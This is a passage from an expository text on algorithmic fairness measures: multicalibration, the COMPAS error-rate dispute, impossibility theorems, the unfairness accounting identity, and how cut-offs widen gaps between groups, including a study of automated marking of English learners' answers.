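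One objection to Spanning is that it is too easy to satisfy, because an algorithm could pass by giving one member of each group a score of 0 and another a score of 1. Nielsen and Stewart reply that they offer it only as one necessary condition, and that such arbitrary scores would probably violate equalised odds. That answers the objection about arbitrary scores, but the test is still weak. In a group of several thousand people with varied scores, almost any algorithm will score some people above the base rate and others below it.

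A second objection is that an error may benefit the group. If every applicant from some group gets a predicted chance of college success above the group's actual success rate, it isn't clear that the group has been wronged. Nielsen and Stewart note that later underperformance could reinforce a stereotype about the group, and that applicants from other groups may be the ones with a complaint. They also suggest a one-sided version of Spanning for such cases, violated only when all of a group's scores fall on the harmful side of its base rate, which for predictions of reoffending means above it.

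### Errors that averages can hide

As Yeom and Tschantz's example showed, errors can cancel, so a group can have a mean error of zero even if the algorithm is wrong about every member. Sorting people by score reveals the problem, because nobody in that group with a positive prediction has the outcome. Calibration within groups rules out this cancellation, and *Panprediction* (2025) uses a two-person version of the example to motivate it.

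Calibration within a group does not rule out giving everyone in it the same score. The bank that scored everyone in group A correctly, at 10% or 40%, and everyone in group B at 20% was calibrated in both groups, since 20% of B's borrowers default. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, describe how this could happen. A lender finds that members of a disadvantaged community rarely repay, focuses on learning to tell other borrowers apart, and assigns the whole community one low probability of repayment. That probability is correct on average, but the lender denies loans to members who would have repaid.

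*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (Petersen, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a second requirement, that scores should separate people with the outcome from people without it about equally well in each group. One measure of separation is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, counting ties as half. In the bank example, this chance is about 66% in group A and 50% in group B, where the scores do no better than random guessing. The two requirements are independent. For example, an algorithm that gave 0.51 to everyone with the outcome and 0.49 to everyone else would separate the two sets of people perfectly but be badly calibrated.

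Errors can also cancel between subgroups. The next table shows invented counts for four groups of 100 people.

| | Score 0.2: people (with the outcome) | Score 0.6: people (with the outcome) | Average score | Base rate | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 25 (0) | 75 (40) | 50% | 40% | +10 points |
| Black women | 75 (20) | 25 (20) | 30% | 40% | −10 points |
| White men | 75 (20) | 25 (20) | 30% | 40% | −10 points |
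| White women | 25 (0) | 75 (40) | 50% | 40% | +10 points |

Black men get an average score 20 percentage points higher than white men or black women, although all three groups have the same base rate. Comparing people only by race or only by sex would miss this gap, because black and white people both have an average score of 40% and a base rate of 40%, as do men and women. The algorithm is also calibrated by race and by sex. For example, of the 100 black people with a score of 20%, 20 have the outcome, and of the 100 with a score of 60%, 60 do.

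Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem after the drawing of electoral districts for partisan advantage. In their example, which uses yes-or-no classifications rather than mean errors, black men and white women get a yes and everybody else gets a no, so half of each race and half of each sex gets a yes. They found similar patterns when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data, so the cancellation can arise without anyone intending it. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later experiments in which common methods for making models fair often passed tests on single attributes but failed on combinations of them.

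### Many overlapping groups

The natural response is to test the combinations as well. Multiaccuracy requires the mean error to be close to zero in every group on a list, where the groups may overlap. The list might contain each race, each sex, each combination of the two, and narrower groups such as black women under 30 who rent their homes. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, write the condition for a group S as

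|E[c(x) × (h(x) − y(x))]| ≤ α,

where y(x) is person x's outcome, c(x) is 1 for members of S and 0 for everyone else, and α is the tolerance.

For two groups that divide up the whole population, exact multiaccuracy is the same as base rate tracking plus a match between the overall averages. For a longer list of groups, it guarantees that the predicted gap equals the true gap for every pair on the list. When multiaccuracy is only approximate, the tolerance α limits an expectation over the whole population, which equals the group's mean error multiplied by the group's share of the population. With α at 1 point, a group that makes up half the population can have a mean error of at most 2 points, and a group that makes up 5% can have one of up to 20 points. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead take the average within each group, so that the tolerance limits the mean error directly, and they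 restrict the list to groups above a minimum size.

Checking a long list of groups one by one can be too slow, so Kim and colleagues train a second model to predict the first one's errors from people's characteristics. If it succeeds, its predictions identify a group whose risk the first model gets wrong. The method depends on the second model being able to represent the relevant groups. In the table of black and white men and women, for example, a regression of the errors on race and sex would reveal the pattern only if it included the combination of the two.

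Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced, requires calibration in every group on the list, rather than just a small mean error. *MCGrad* (2025) describes a practical check that compares the average score with the average outcome within each score interval of each group. Exact multicalibration implies exact multiaccuracy, by the same proof that opened this section. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also use multicalibration to address the flat score. If the available data can identify the community's creditworthy members, the list can include them as a group, and giving them all a low score will then violate multicalibration. Actuaries have begun to apply the same idea to premiums.

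Calibrated multiaccuracy, which combines global calibration with multiaccuracy, is stronger than multiaccuracy alone but weaker than multicalibration. Suppose that groups A and B are the same size and that half of each has a score of 0.2 and half has 0.6. The outcome rates at these scores are 30% and 50% in A, and 10% and 70% in B. Both groups have an average score and a base rate of 40%, and the scores are calibrated over the two groups combined. Calibrated multiaccuracy therefore holds, and the predicted and true gaps are both zero. But a score of 0.6 means a 50% risk in A and a 70% risk in B, so predictive equity and multicalibration both fail.

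The stronger conditions need more data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* finds that, apart from logarithmic factors, the number of cases needed to reach a calibration error of ε grows as 1/ε² for global calibration alone. Global calibration needs relatively few cases because an algorithm can achieve it by predicting the overall average for everybody. For multicalibration, the number grows as 1/ε³ in the worst case if the list of groups may lengthen as ε shrinks. Halving the error then takes about eight times as many cases instead of four. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, prove that if the algorithm may use some randomness in its predictions, the number for the intermediate condition grows as 1/ε^(5/2), so halving the error takes nearly six times as many cases.

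Mean errors are much easier to estimate for many groups at once. Kearns and colleagues calculate that if d yes-or-no traits define 2^d groups, the number of cases needed to estimate one average per group to within ε is proportional to d/ε². Going from 10 traits to 20 raises the number of groups from about a thousand to about a million but only doubles the data needed. This precision is relative to the whole population, so the estimate for a rare combination of traits can still be far off. Finding the worst group among a million is also hard, because for many kinds of group lists no known method is both fast and certain to succeed.

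*From fair predictions to just decisions* (2022) argues that anti-discrimination law protects too few attributes, because any group whose risk an algorithm systematically misjudges has a claim to protection. It proposes "error fairness", under which errors must be statistically independent of every characteristic, recorded or not. Taken literally, even scores that match each person's true risk would fail this test. If a borrower's true risk and score are both 10%, the error is +10 points if they repay and −90 if they default. If both are 40%, the error is +40 or −60. The average error is zero in each case, but the distribution of errors depends on the borrower's characteristics. The paper's own measure, the share of the variation in errors that a regression on recorded characteristics can explain, is closer to multiaccuracy.

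No list can contain every possible group, because base rate tracking for all of them would require perfect predictions, as Ana and Ben's loans illustrated. Nielsen and Stewart prove that the same is true of calibration and Spanning. Kearns and colleagues point out that one could always accuse an imperfect classifier of unfairness to the group of people it misclassified. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues consider an auditor who waits for the outcomes and then picks out a set of people who did better than their scores predicted. The algorithm may have overlooked something about these people, or they may have been lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore admit only groups that a computation of limited complexity could pick out from people's data before the outcomes are known.

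## Equal error rates and the gap between groups

Calibration compares people with the same score, while equalised odds compares people with the same outcome. Under equalised odds, people who reoffend should have the same average score in every group, and so should people who do not. An algorithm can do well on one comparison and badly on the other, as COMPAS did.

### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters kept the defendants awaiting trial, matched them to court and jail records, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, and ProPublica treated medium and high together as "higher risk".

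| | Low | Higher risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants, not rearrested | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black defendants, rearrested | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White defendants, not rearrested | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White defendants, rearrested | 461 | 505 | 966 |

These counts give false positive rates of 45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Among people with a new arrest, 28% of the black defendants and 48% of the white defendants had a low rating. In a ProPublica regression that held criminal history, age, sex and later reoffending constant, black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.

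In a statement now published as Equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe rejected the charge of racial bias. Its defence compared black and white defendants who had received the same rating. By ProPublica's own counts, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a higher-risk rating were arrested again. Both sides calculated their percentages from the same table. ProPublica divided by the number of people in each group who were, or were not, arrested again, while Northpointe divided by the number in each group with a given rating.

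The two groups also had different base rates of rearrest, 51% for the black defendants and 39% for the white defendants. That difference explains why the two sides could not both get what they wanted.

### The impossibility theorems

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equation that connects the base rate to the quantities in dispute. Let FPR and FNR be the false positive and false negative rates, and let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of people with a high rating who have the outcome. Then

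FPR = μ/(1 − μ) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The equation comes from counting high ratings. In a group of N people, μN have the outcome, and a share 1 − FNR of them get a high rating. For each of these correct high ratings, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. Dividing the number of mistaken high ratings by the (1 − μ)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate.

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, at least one of the error rates must differ, unless everyone rated high risk has the outcome or nobody with the outcome is rated high risk. The effect is large at the base rates in Broward County. If both groups had the PPV (61%) and false negative rate (37%) that ProPublica found for all defendants together, the false positive rates would have to be about 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. Chouldechova found unequal error rates in COMPAS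 across the whole range of possible cut-offs, so ProPublica's decision to count medium scores as higher risk did not create the disparity.

Chouldechova's equation applies to ratings of high or low. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. Here, f⁺ is the average score of people without the outcome, and f⁻ is the average of 1 minus the score for people with it. If every score is 0 or 1, these are the ordinary false positive and false negative rates. Equalised odds requires both groups to have the same f⁺ and the same f⁻.

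Calibration within groups makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. The excess score of people without the outcome must then exactly offset the shortfall of people with it:

(1 − μ) × f⁺ = μ × f⁻.

At a base rate of 50%, f⁻ must equal f⁺, while at a base rate of 30%, f⁻ must be 7/3 times f⁺. A single pair of numbers can satisfy both equations only if both numbers are zero, which means that everyone with the outcome has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0. So calibration within groups and equalised odds can hold together only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. The proof uses only scores and outcomes, so it applies to a judge's estimates as much as to a computer's. Kleinberg and colleagues show that even coming close to meeting all the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions.

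*On Fairness and Calibration*, by Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, gives a method that can sometimes equalise one of the two errors while keeping calibration. Suppose the base rates are 50% in group A and 30% in group B, and the best calibrated scores available have an f⁺ of 0.2 in A and 0.1 in B. A's f⁺ cannot be lowered with the available scores, so the method raises B's. It replaces the scores of a random half of group B with the group's base rate, 30%. B's f⁺ rises to 0.2 and its scores remain calibrated, so the predicted gap is still correct. But B's f⁻ doubles from 0.23 to 0.47, while A's stays at 0.2.

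Pleiss and colleagues prove that no calibrated method can do better than this one, but they find it unsatisfactory. They expect that most practitioners would object to discarding at random what is known about a patient or a defendant.

### Mean error in terms of error rates

Calibration within groups is stricter than base rate tracking, so one might hope to escape the theorem by asking only for the weaker condition. Stewart and colleagues show that this doesn't work. Their proof starts by writing a group's average score in terms of its two errors. People without the outcome make up a share 1 − μ of the group and have an average score of f⁺. People with it make up a share μ and have an average score of 1 − f⁻. So

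E(h) = (1 − μ) × f⁺ + μ × (1 − f⁻),

and subtracting the base rate gives the mean error:

e = f⁺ − μ(f⁺ + f⁻).

Two groups with the same f⁺ and f⁻ can therefore have different mean errors. Suppose the base rates are 50% in group A and 30% in group B, and both errors are 0.3 in both groups. Group A's mean error is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0, and group B's is 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.12. The algorithm overstates B's average risk by 12 percentage points and gets A's right, even though people with the same outcome have the same average error in both groups. The gap arises because a larger share of B's members lack the outcome, and their scores can only be too high.

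Under equalised odds, the difference between the mean errors is

e_A − e_B = −(f⁺ + f⁻) × (μ_A − μ_B).

Base rate tracking requires the predicted risk gap between two groups to equal the true gap. If both groups have the same error rates, f⁺ and f⁻, this is possible only when their base rates are equal or when f⁺ and f⁻ are both zero, which means the predictions are perfect.

Stewart and colleagues state the same theorem for the ratio equality and omit the proof because it is so similar, but that version needs another exception. A group's average score divided by its base rate is f⁺/μ + 1 − f⁺ − f⁻. If f⁺ is zero, meaning that nobody without the outcome has a positive score, this ratio doesn't depend on the base rate. For example, an algorithm that gave a score of 0.5 to everyone with the outcome and 0 to everyone else would satisfy both equalised odds and the ratio equality at any base rates,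 although it is not perfect. The theorem does hold for ratios whenever f⁺ is positive.

### How equal errors shrink the gap

The gap inequality doesn't conflict with equalised odds. In fact, it follows from it. Take the average-score formula for two groups with the same errors and subtract one from the other:

predicted gap = true gap × (1 − f⁺ − f⁻).

Both errors lie between 0 and 1, so the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1. The predicted gap is therefore never larger in size than the true gap, so the absolute inequality always holds. The signed inequality also holds when A is the group with the higher base rate. In the example, the factor is 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4 and the true gap is 20 points, so the predicted gap is 0.4 × 20 = 8 points, the difference between the average scores of 50% and 42%.

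The factor is also the difference between the average scores of people with and without the outcome. An algorithm that separates these two sets poorly predicts only a small part of the gap between groups. If it separates them worse than chance, the factor is negative and the predicted gap has the wrong direction, though it is still no larger in size than the true gap.

Base rate tracking forbids both overstating and understating the gap between groups, and it conflicts with equalised odds only because it forbids understating. A predictor can therefore have equal error rates and still protect the higher-risk group from an exaggerated gap. But if the average score over everyone matches the average outcome, base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, equalised odds always overstates the lower-risk group's risk.

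The inequality can also hold when error rates are unequal. If B's errors stay at 0.3 each while A's f⁺ is 0.4 and its f⁻ is 0.2, members of A score 10 points higher than members of B with the same outcome. A's average score is 60%, so the predicted gap is 18 points and the inequality still holds. The predicted gap exceeds the true gap only when A's disadvantage is larger. With errors of 0.45 and 0.15, for example, A's average score is 65% and the predicted gap is 23 points. So unequal error rates of the kind ProPublica found do not by themselves show that an algorithm exaggerates the difference in risk.

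### The accounting identity

In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) measure how far an algorithm departs from each condition, rather than asking only whether the condition holds. They prove that if the scores are globally calibrated, the departures must add up to a fixed total.

They measure miscalibration by comparing people with the same score. At each score, take A's outcome rate minus B's. Then add these differences up over all the scores, weighting each by

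(share of the population with that score) × a(1 − a),

where a is group A's share of the people with that score. The weight is zero where only one group appears. The result is the net miscalibration. The net imbalance is the same calculation with the roles of score and outcome exchanged. It takes A's average score minus B's among people with the outcome, and again among people without it, and adds the two with the corresponding weights. For a yes-or-no outcome,

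net imbalance + net miscalibration = MSE × (A's share of people with the outcome − A's share of people without it).

MSE is the mean squared error, the average of (score − outcome)² over everyone. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget. When the base rates differ and the predictions are imperfect, the budget isn't zero, so the imbalance and the miscalibration cannot both be zero. This implies the impossibility theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues.

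Suppose two groups are the same size, and the base rate is 50% in group A and 30% in group B. Group A then makes up 62.5% of the people with the outcome and 41.7% of those without it, a difference of 20.8 percentage points. The table compares two simple ways of scoring the groups.

| Scores | MSE | Budget | Net imbalance | Net miscalibration | Predicted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% for everyone | 0.240 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 | 0 points |
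| Each group's base rate | 0.230 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0 | 20 points |

Giving everyone the same score produces no imbalance, but that score corresponds to a 50% risk for members of A and a 30% risk for members of B. Scoring people by their group's base rate is calibrated within groups, but members of A score 20 points higher than members of B with the same outcome. Base-rate scoring is also slightly more accurate than a single score, so the budget is slightly smaller.

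The last two columns of the table are closely related, and the exact relationship follows from a step in Elzayn and Goldin's proof. If group A makes up a share p of the population, the covariance between membership in A and any quantity is p(1 − p) times the difference between the groups' averages. Here, the quantity is the outcome minus the score.

1. The difference between the groups' averages is (μ_A − E_A(h)) − (μ_B − E_B(h)), which is the true gap minus the predicted gap.
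2. Global calibration makes the average of outcome minus score zero at every score. The covariance can therefore come only from differences between members of A and B who share a score.
3. Adding up those differences over all the scores, with the weights given above, gives the net miscalibration.

It follows that

net miscalibration = p(1 − p) × (true gap − predicted gap).

The earlier example, in which 14 of 50 low scorers in A and 12 of 80 in B had the outcome, confirms this. The true gap was 20 points and the predicted gap was 12. Low scorers were 65% of everyone, 5/13 of them were in A, and their outcome rates differed by 13 points between the groups. The net miscalibration was therefore 0.65 × (5/13) × (8/13) × 0.13 = 0.02, all of it at the low score. The formula also gives 0.25 × (0.20 − 0.12) = 0.02.

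For globally calibrated scores, then, the gap inequality holds exactly when the net miscalibration is zero or positive. This means that, on balance, members of the higher-risk group have the outcome at least as often as members of the other group with the same score. If they have it less often on balance, the scores exaggerate the gap. The condition need not hold at every score, because a difference in one direction at low scores can cancel one in the other direction at high scores.

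Substituting this into the identity relates the gap to the error rates. The predicted gap equals the true gap only if the net imbalance equals the budget, and the gap inequality fails exactly when the net imbalance exceeds the budget. Under the inequality, the higher-risk group can therefore score higher than the other group among people with the same outcome, but only up to a limit that tightens as the predictions become more accurate.

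At the other extreme, equalised odds leaves no imbalance, so miscalibration makes up the whole of their combined total. The predicted gap then equals the true gap multiplied by the share of the variation in outcomes that the scores explain. This follows because, for globally calibrated scores, that share equals the average score of people with the outcome minus the average score of people without it. If the scores explain a quarter of the variation, a true gap of 20 percentage points becomes a predicted gap of 5.

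Elzayn and Goldin ran two sets of experiments, using COMPAS data, American census records on income, German credit records and a Portuguese bank's marketing data. In the first, they trained four common kinds of model on a growing number of features and adjusted the scores to be globally calibrated. The measured total closely followed the predicted line and fell as the models became more accurate. This confirms that the quantities can be estimated from ordinary samples, but it doesn't test the identity itself, which follows from algebra.

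The second set is more informative. Elzayn and Goldin tested methods from two widely used fairness toolkits, along with their own model, which penalized imbalance. Methods that reduced either imbalance or miscalibration tended to increase the other and to make the predictions less accurate, which enlarged the budget. On the COMPAS data, penalizing imbalance among people who reoffended changed the imbalance among everyone else so much that it reversed direction.

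Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements in yes-or-no prediction. This is true of the net total, but a small total can consist of a large imbalance against one group and a large miscalibration in the opposite direction. The identity is no basis for preferring one split to another.

### How large the disparity in error rates must be

The impossibility theorems imply that some disparity in error rates must exist, but not how large it is or which group it affects. Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, answers both questions under two assumptions. The first is that people with the same score have the same outcome rate in both groups, and that this rate rises with the score. The second is that the ratio of group A members to group B members rises steadily with the score (a monotone likelihood ratio). In the COMPAS data, black and white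 defendants with the same score reoffend at approximately equal rates, and the ratio of black to white defendants rises with the score.

Under these assumptions, wherever one sets the cut-off for a high rating, the group with the higher base rate has a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate. (The only exceptions are cut-offs that give everyone the same rating.) Equalising even one of the two error rates is therefore impossible. Camp also proves that at least one of the following must hold:

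- FNR_B / FNR_A ≥ μ_A / μ_B
- FPR_A / FPR_B ≥ (1 − μ_B) / (1 − μ_A)

With the Broward County base rates, the right-hand sides are about 1.31 and 1.25. The actual ratios were 1.70 for false negatives and 1.91 for false positives, so both conditions held, with ratios well above the bounds. Because the bounds are minimums, they do not establish that base rates account for the full disparity in COMPAS, but they do rule out equal error rates for any tool whose scores have this pattern.

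Camp argues that error rates are a poor way to detect bias, because they depend heavily on people who are far from the cut-off. He uses the example of a hypothetical county where police arrest many more black residents for minor offences. Suppose these arrests added 1,795 black defendants to ProPublica's counts, all with low scores and no later arrest. The false positive rate for black defendants would fall from 45% to 22%, just below the rate for white defendants, even though nobody's score had changed and the police had behaved worse.

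The example is a good reason not to treat a disparity in error rates as a measure of an algorithm's bias, but the disparity can still be harmful. Chouldechova points out that it leads directly to unequal punishment if a high rating brings a harsher penalty. If a higher-risk rating meant 100 extra days in jail, black defendants who would not have reoffended would have spent an average of 21 more days in jail than white defendants who would not have reoffended.

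### Outcomes that are not yes or no

The theorems above apply to yes-or-no outcomes. Elzayn and Goldin extend equalised odds to outcomes that are amounts, such as a year's insurance claims. Their version requires people with the same outcome to have the same average score in both groups. It can hold alongside calibration within groups even if the base rates differ and the predictions are imperfect.

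In their example, restated in dollars, claims are spread evenly between $0 and $1,000. The insurer can tell only whether a customer's claims will be above or below $500, and predicts $750 or $250 accordingly. Group A makes up 90% of the customers above $500 and 10% of those below. Within each half, group membership is unrelated to claims. The scores are therefore calibrated within both groups. Two people with the same claims always have the same score, so the two groups' errors are equal too. The average claim and the average prediction are both $700 in A and $300 in B, so the true gap and the predicted gap are both $400.

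But when the outcome is an amount, equal errors also no longer guarantee that the predicted gap stays within the true one. In a modified version of the example, the groups are the same size and differ only near the middle of the range of claims. Group A makes up 10% of the customers with claims between $400 and $500, 90% of those between $500 and $600, and half of everyone else. The share of A's members in the upper of these two bands is then 16 percentage points higher than B's, and the share in the lower band is 16 points lower. The average claim is $100 higher in the upper band, so the true gap is $16. The prediction is $500 higher, so the predicted gap is $80, five times the true gap. People with the same claims still have the same score, and the scores are still globally calibrated.

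The exaggeration comes from the jump in the prediction at $500. Elzayn and Goldin give two conditions that together restore the impossibility theorem. Group A's share must consistently rise, or consistently fall, with the outcome, and the average score must never change by more than the outcome does. These conditions also restore the gap inequality under equal errors. The shortfall, meaning the actual claim minus the average prediction, then never falls as claims rise, so the group with more of the large claims has an average shortfall at least as large as the other group's. An insurer whose predictions jump between a few price bands can't assume that the second condition holds.

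### Separating the score from the classification

Every impossibility result so far applies both requirements to the same output, whether a score or a rating. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, apply calibration to the score and equal error rates to the yes-or-no classification that a cut-off produces from it. Both requirements can then hold even when base rates differ.

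Suppose that the base rates are 50% in group A and 30% in group B, and that an algorithm rates people high or low with false positive and false negative rates of 20% in both groups. Among people with a high rating, 80% of A and 63% of B have the outcome. Among people with a low rating, 20% of A and about 10% of B do. If each person's score is the percentage for their group and rating, the scores are calibrated within groups, so they average 50% in A and 30% in B, and the predicted gap equals the true gap. Any cut-off above 20% and up to 63% reproduces the ratings and therefore gives equal error rates. The scores themselves still fail equalised odds, because people with the outcome have an average score of 68% in A and 52% in B.

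The method works only if, in each group, people with a high rating have the outcome at a rate at or above the cut-off and people with a low rating have it at a rate below the cut-off. In the example, a lender or judge who acted only on risks above 70% would treat everyone in B as low-risk, so the error rates would no longer match. More informative data makes lower error rates possible in both groups, which widens the range of cut-offs that work.

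Reich and Vijaykumar applied the method to the Broward County data with a cut-off of 54%, the lowest probability that corresponded to a higher-risk rating. The method removed the disparity in error rates between black and white defendants while keeping the scores calibrated. They also predicted whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and bills, as a stand-in for repaying a loan. With the most accurate scores, 79.5% of the creditworthy applicants with higher education would have got a loan, against 66.1% of those without it. With their method, the figure was 72.7% for both groups, and the lender's loss, on the scale they used, rose from 0.517 to 0.532.

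The adjustment works partly by assigning some scores at random, as in the method of Pleiss and colleagues. It also leaves a high rating with a different meaning in each group, 80% in A and 63% in B in the example. Northpointe said COMPAS avoided this inequality, but Chouldechova's equation shows that it is unavoidable once the error rates are equal. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, instead require high and low ratings to mean the same thing in both groups, which a single cut-off on calibrated scores generally does not achieve. Among the classifications that meet this requirement, they look for the one whose error rates are closest to equal.

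## When scores become decisions

Scores that predict the gap between two groups exactly can still lead to decisions that exaggerate it. Menghani, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact*, give an extreme case. Every defendant in group A has a 51% chance of reoffending, every defendant in group B has a 49% chance, and an algorithm scores them all correctly. If a court rates anyone with a score above 50% as high-risk, everyone in A gets that rating and nobody in B does.

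The scores are calibrated within groups, and the predicted gap and the true gap are both 2 percentage points. But the decision gap, the share of A rated high minus the share of B rated high, is 100 points. If a high rating counts as a prediction of 1 and a low rating as 0, the ratings overstate A's risk by 49 points and understate B's by 49. The gap inequality therefore holds for the scores but fails by 98 points for the decisions.

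The court gains very little in return. If the groups are the same size, its ratings are right for 51% of defendants. Giving everyone the same rating would be right for 50% and leave no gap.

A cut-off can also hide a gap. Suppose a court rates anyone with a risk above 50% as high risk. If everyone in A had a 90% risk and everyone in B a 60% risk, the court would rate them all high, and a true gap of 30 points would become a decision gap of zero. The size of the decision gap depends on how many people in each group have scores near the cut-off. If the risks in A were instead spread evenly from 41% to 61%, and those in B from 39% to 59%, then 55% of A and 45% of B would get a high rating. The decision gap would be 10 points, five times the true gap of 2 points.

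Cut-offs can also undo predictive equity. Benger and Ligett applied the most accurate yes-or-no rule to FICO credit scores calibrated for both white and black borrowers. Among those predicted to repay, 91% of the white borrowers and 79% of the black borrowers did. These rates differed because the rule treats everyone above the cut-off alike, while the white borrowers above it had higher scores on average. Making the rate 91% in both groups reduced accuracy only from 88.2% to 86.8%, but it required using separate rules for the two groups and making some decisions at random.

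### The part that rounding adds

Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, divide a decision gap into a part already present in the outcomes and a part added by rounding scores to yes or no. In their example, a company's managers have hired 51% of male applicants and 49% of female applicants. A model learns these rates, and the company then hires anyone whose predicted chance of being hired is at least 50%, which means all the men and none of the women.

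Rounding raises each man's score from 0.51 to 1 and lowers each woman's from 0.49 to 0. Plecko and Bareinboim use the term "margin complement" for the decision minus the score. It is +49 points for men and −49 for women, so rounding adds 98 points to the 2-point gap inherited from past hiring.

Since each decision equals the score plus the margin complement, the same is true of the group averages. If m is a group's average margin complement, then

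decision gap = predicted gap + (m_A − m_B).

With ideal predictions, the predicted gap equals the true gap. With imperfect ones, the scores may contribute an error of their own:

decision gap − true gap = (e_A − e_B) + (m_A − m_B).

An auditor who has both the scores and the decisions can therefore work out how much of an exaggerated gap comes from the model and how much from the cut-off.

Plecko and Bareinboim also trace each part along the causal routes that connect group membership to the decision. A direct effect does not pass through any other recorded characteristic. An indirect effect passes through something that group membership influences, such as education. A spurious effect comes from a background factor, such as age, that is associated with group membership but not caused by it.

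Suppose that 60% of male applicants and 50% of female applicants have a PhD. Managers have hired 60% of women with a PhD and 10% of women without one, and both rates are 2 percentage points higher for men. A model predicts these rates correctly. If the company uses a cut-off of 50%, it hires everyone with a PhD and nobody else.

| Route | Gap in past hiring | Added by the cut-off | Gap in new decisions |
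|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2 points | −2 | 0 points |
| Through PhDs | 5 points | +5 | 10 points |
| Total | 7 points | +3 | 10 points |

The cut-off removes the direct advantage of being a man but doubles the advantage men get from having more PhDs. The net change, an increase of 3 points, doesn't show either effect separately.

This matters for business necessity, a defence in American discrimination law that can allow an employer to use a job-related characteristic even if it disadvantages a group. Plecko and Bareinboim propose two versions. If PhDs are a weak business necessity, the company may pass on the 5 points inherited through them, but its cut-off must not add to them. If PhDs are a strong business necessity, the cut-off may add any amount. A court that accepts PhDs as relevant to the job has not yet decided which version applies.

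Plecko and Bareinboim applied the method to 2018 census data on US government employees. They imagined a department that paid a starting bonus to anyone with a predicted chance above 50% of earning more than $50,000. Men had a direct advantage in earnings, and the cut-off added to it. Estimates for separate causal routes depend on an assumed causal diagram with no unrecorded common causes, but the split between model and cut-off requires only arithmetic.

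### False positives minus false negatives

We can check whether yes-or-no predictions satisfy the gap inequality without knowing the scores behind them. Let TP be the share of a group's members who have the outcome and a positive prediction, FP the share with a positive prediction but no outcome, and FN the share with the outcome but a negative prediction.

1. The share of the group with a positive prediction is TP + FP.
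2. The share with the outcome, which is the base rate, is TP + FN.
3. Subtracting the base rate from the predicted share gives the mean error: e = FP − FN.

These are shares of the whole group, unlike the false positive and false negative rates. In the earlier table of low and high ratings, group A had 20 false positives and 10 false negatives among 100 people, so the ratings overstated its risk by 10 points. Group B had 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, so the ratings understated its risk by 8 points. Together, these errors made the decision gap 18 points wider than the true gap.

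Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *BRIDGE the Gap* to study automated marking of short written answers in science. They compare how often students who are still learning English and all other students get the top mark. Marks from human raters serve as the true outcomes. Because the top mark is desirable, an exaggerated gap harms the English learners, who get it less often.

The data came from five questions in California's eighth-grade science test, each with about 200,000 answers. To imitate a question with little data, the researchers trained the language model BERT on 1% of the available training answers, and they repeated the training ten times. The model widened the gap in top marks by a statistically significant amount on every question. The increase averaged 1.2 percentage points and ranged from 0.7 to 1.6, making the gap 3.4% to 9.0% wider than in the human marks.

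Wang and colleagues blame the scarcity of examples. Top-scoring answers by English learners made up less than 1% of all answers, so errors on them add little to the average error that the model is trained to minimise. The model may learn to treat fluent phrasing as a sign of knowledge, giving fluent speakers too many top marks and English learners too few. But it must also give each answer a single mark, and this rounding could widen the gap even if its underlying probabilities were correct.

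To try to reduce the excess gap, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite top-scoring answers by other students in the style of English learners, and added 20 of the rewritten answers to the training data. The excess gap shrank on four questions, in one case from 1.35 points to 0.50, but grew on the fifth from 1.56 to 1.70. Adding 20 real top-scoring answers by English learners instead produced the same increase on the fifth question, and reduced the 1.35-point gap only to 1.31. The scarcity of such answers in the training data probably explains part of the widening on some questions, but not all of it.

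An earlier study of the same test by an overlapping team seems to disagree. *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found no significant change in the gap between average marks on questions with about 30,000 or 1,000 answers by English learners. However, the set with about 1,000 contained only five questions, and the researchers used a statistical test that ranks the differences across questions. With five questions, its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0625, so it could not have found a significant difference even if the model had widened the gap on every question. On questions with about 200 answers by English learners, training on equal numbers from both groups made the gap significantly narrower than in the human marks.

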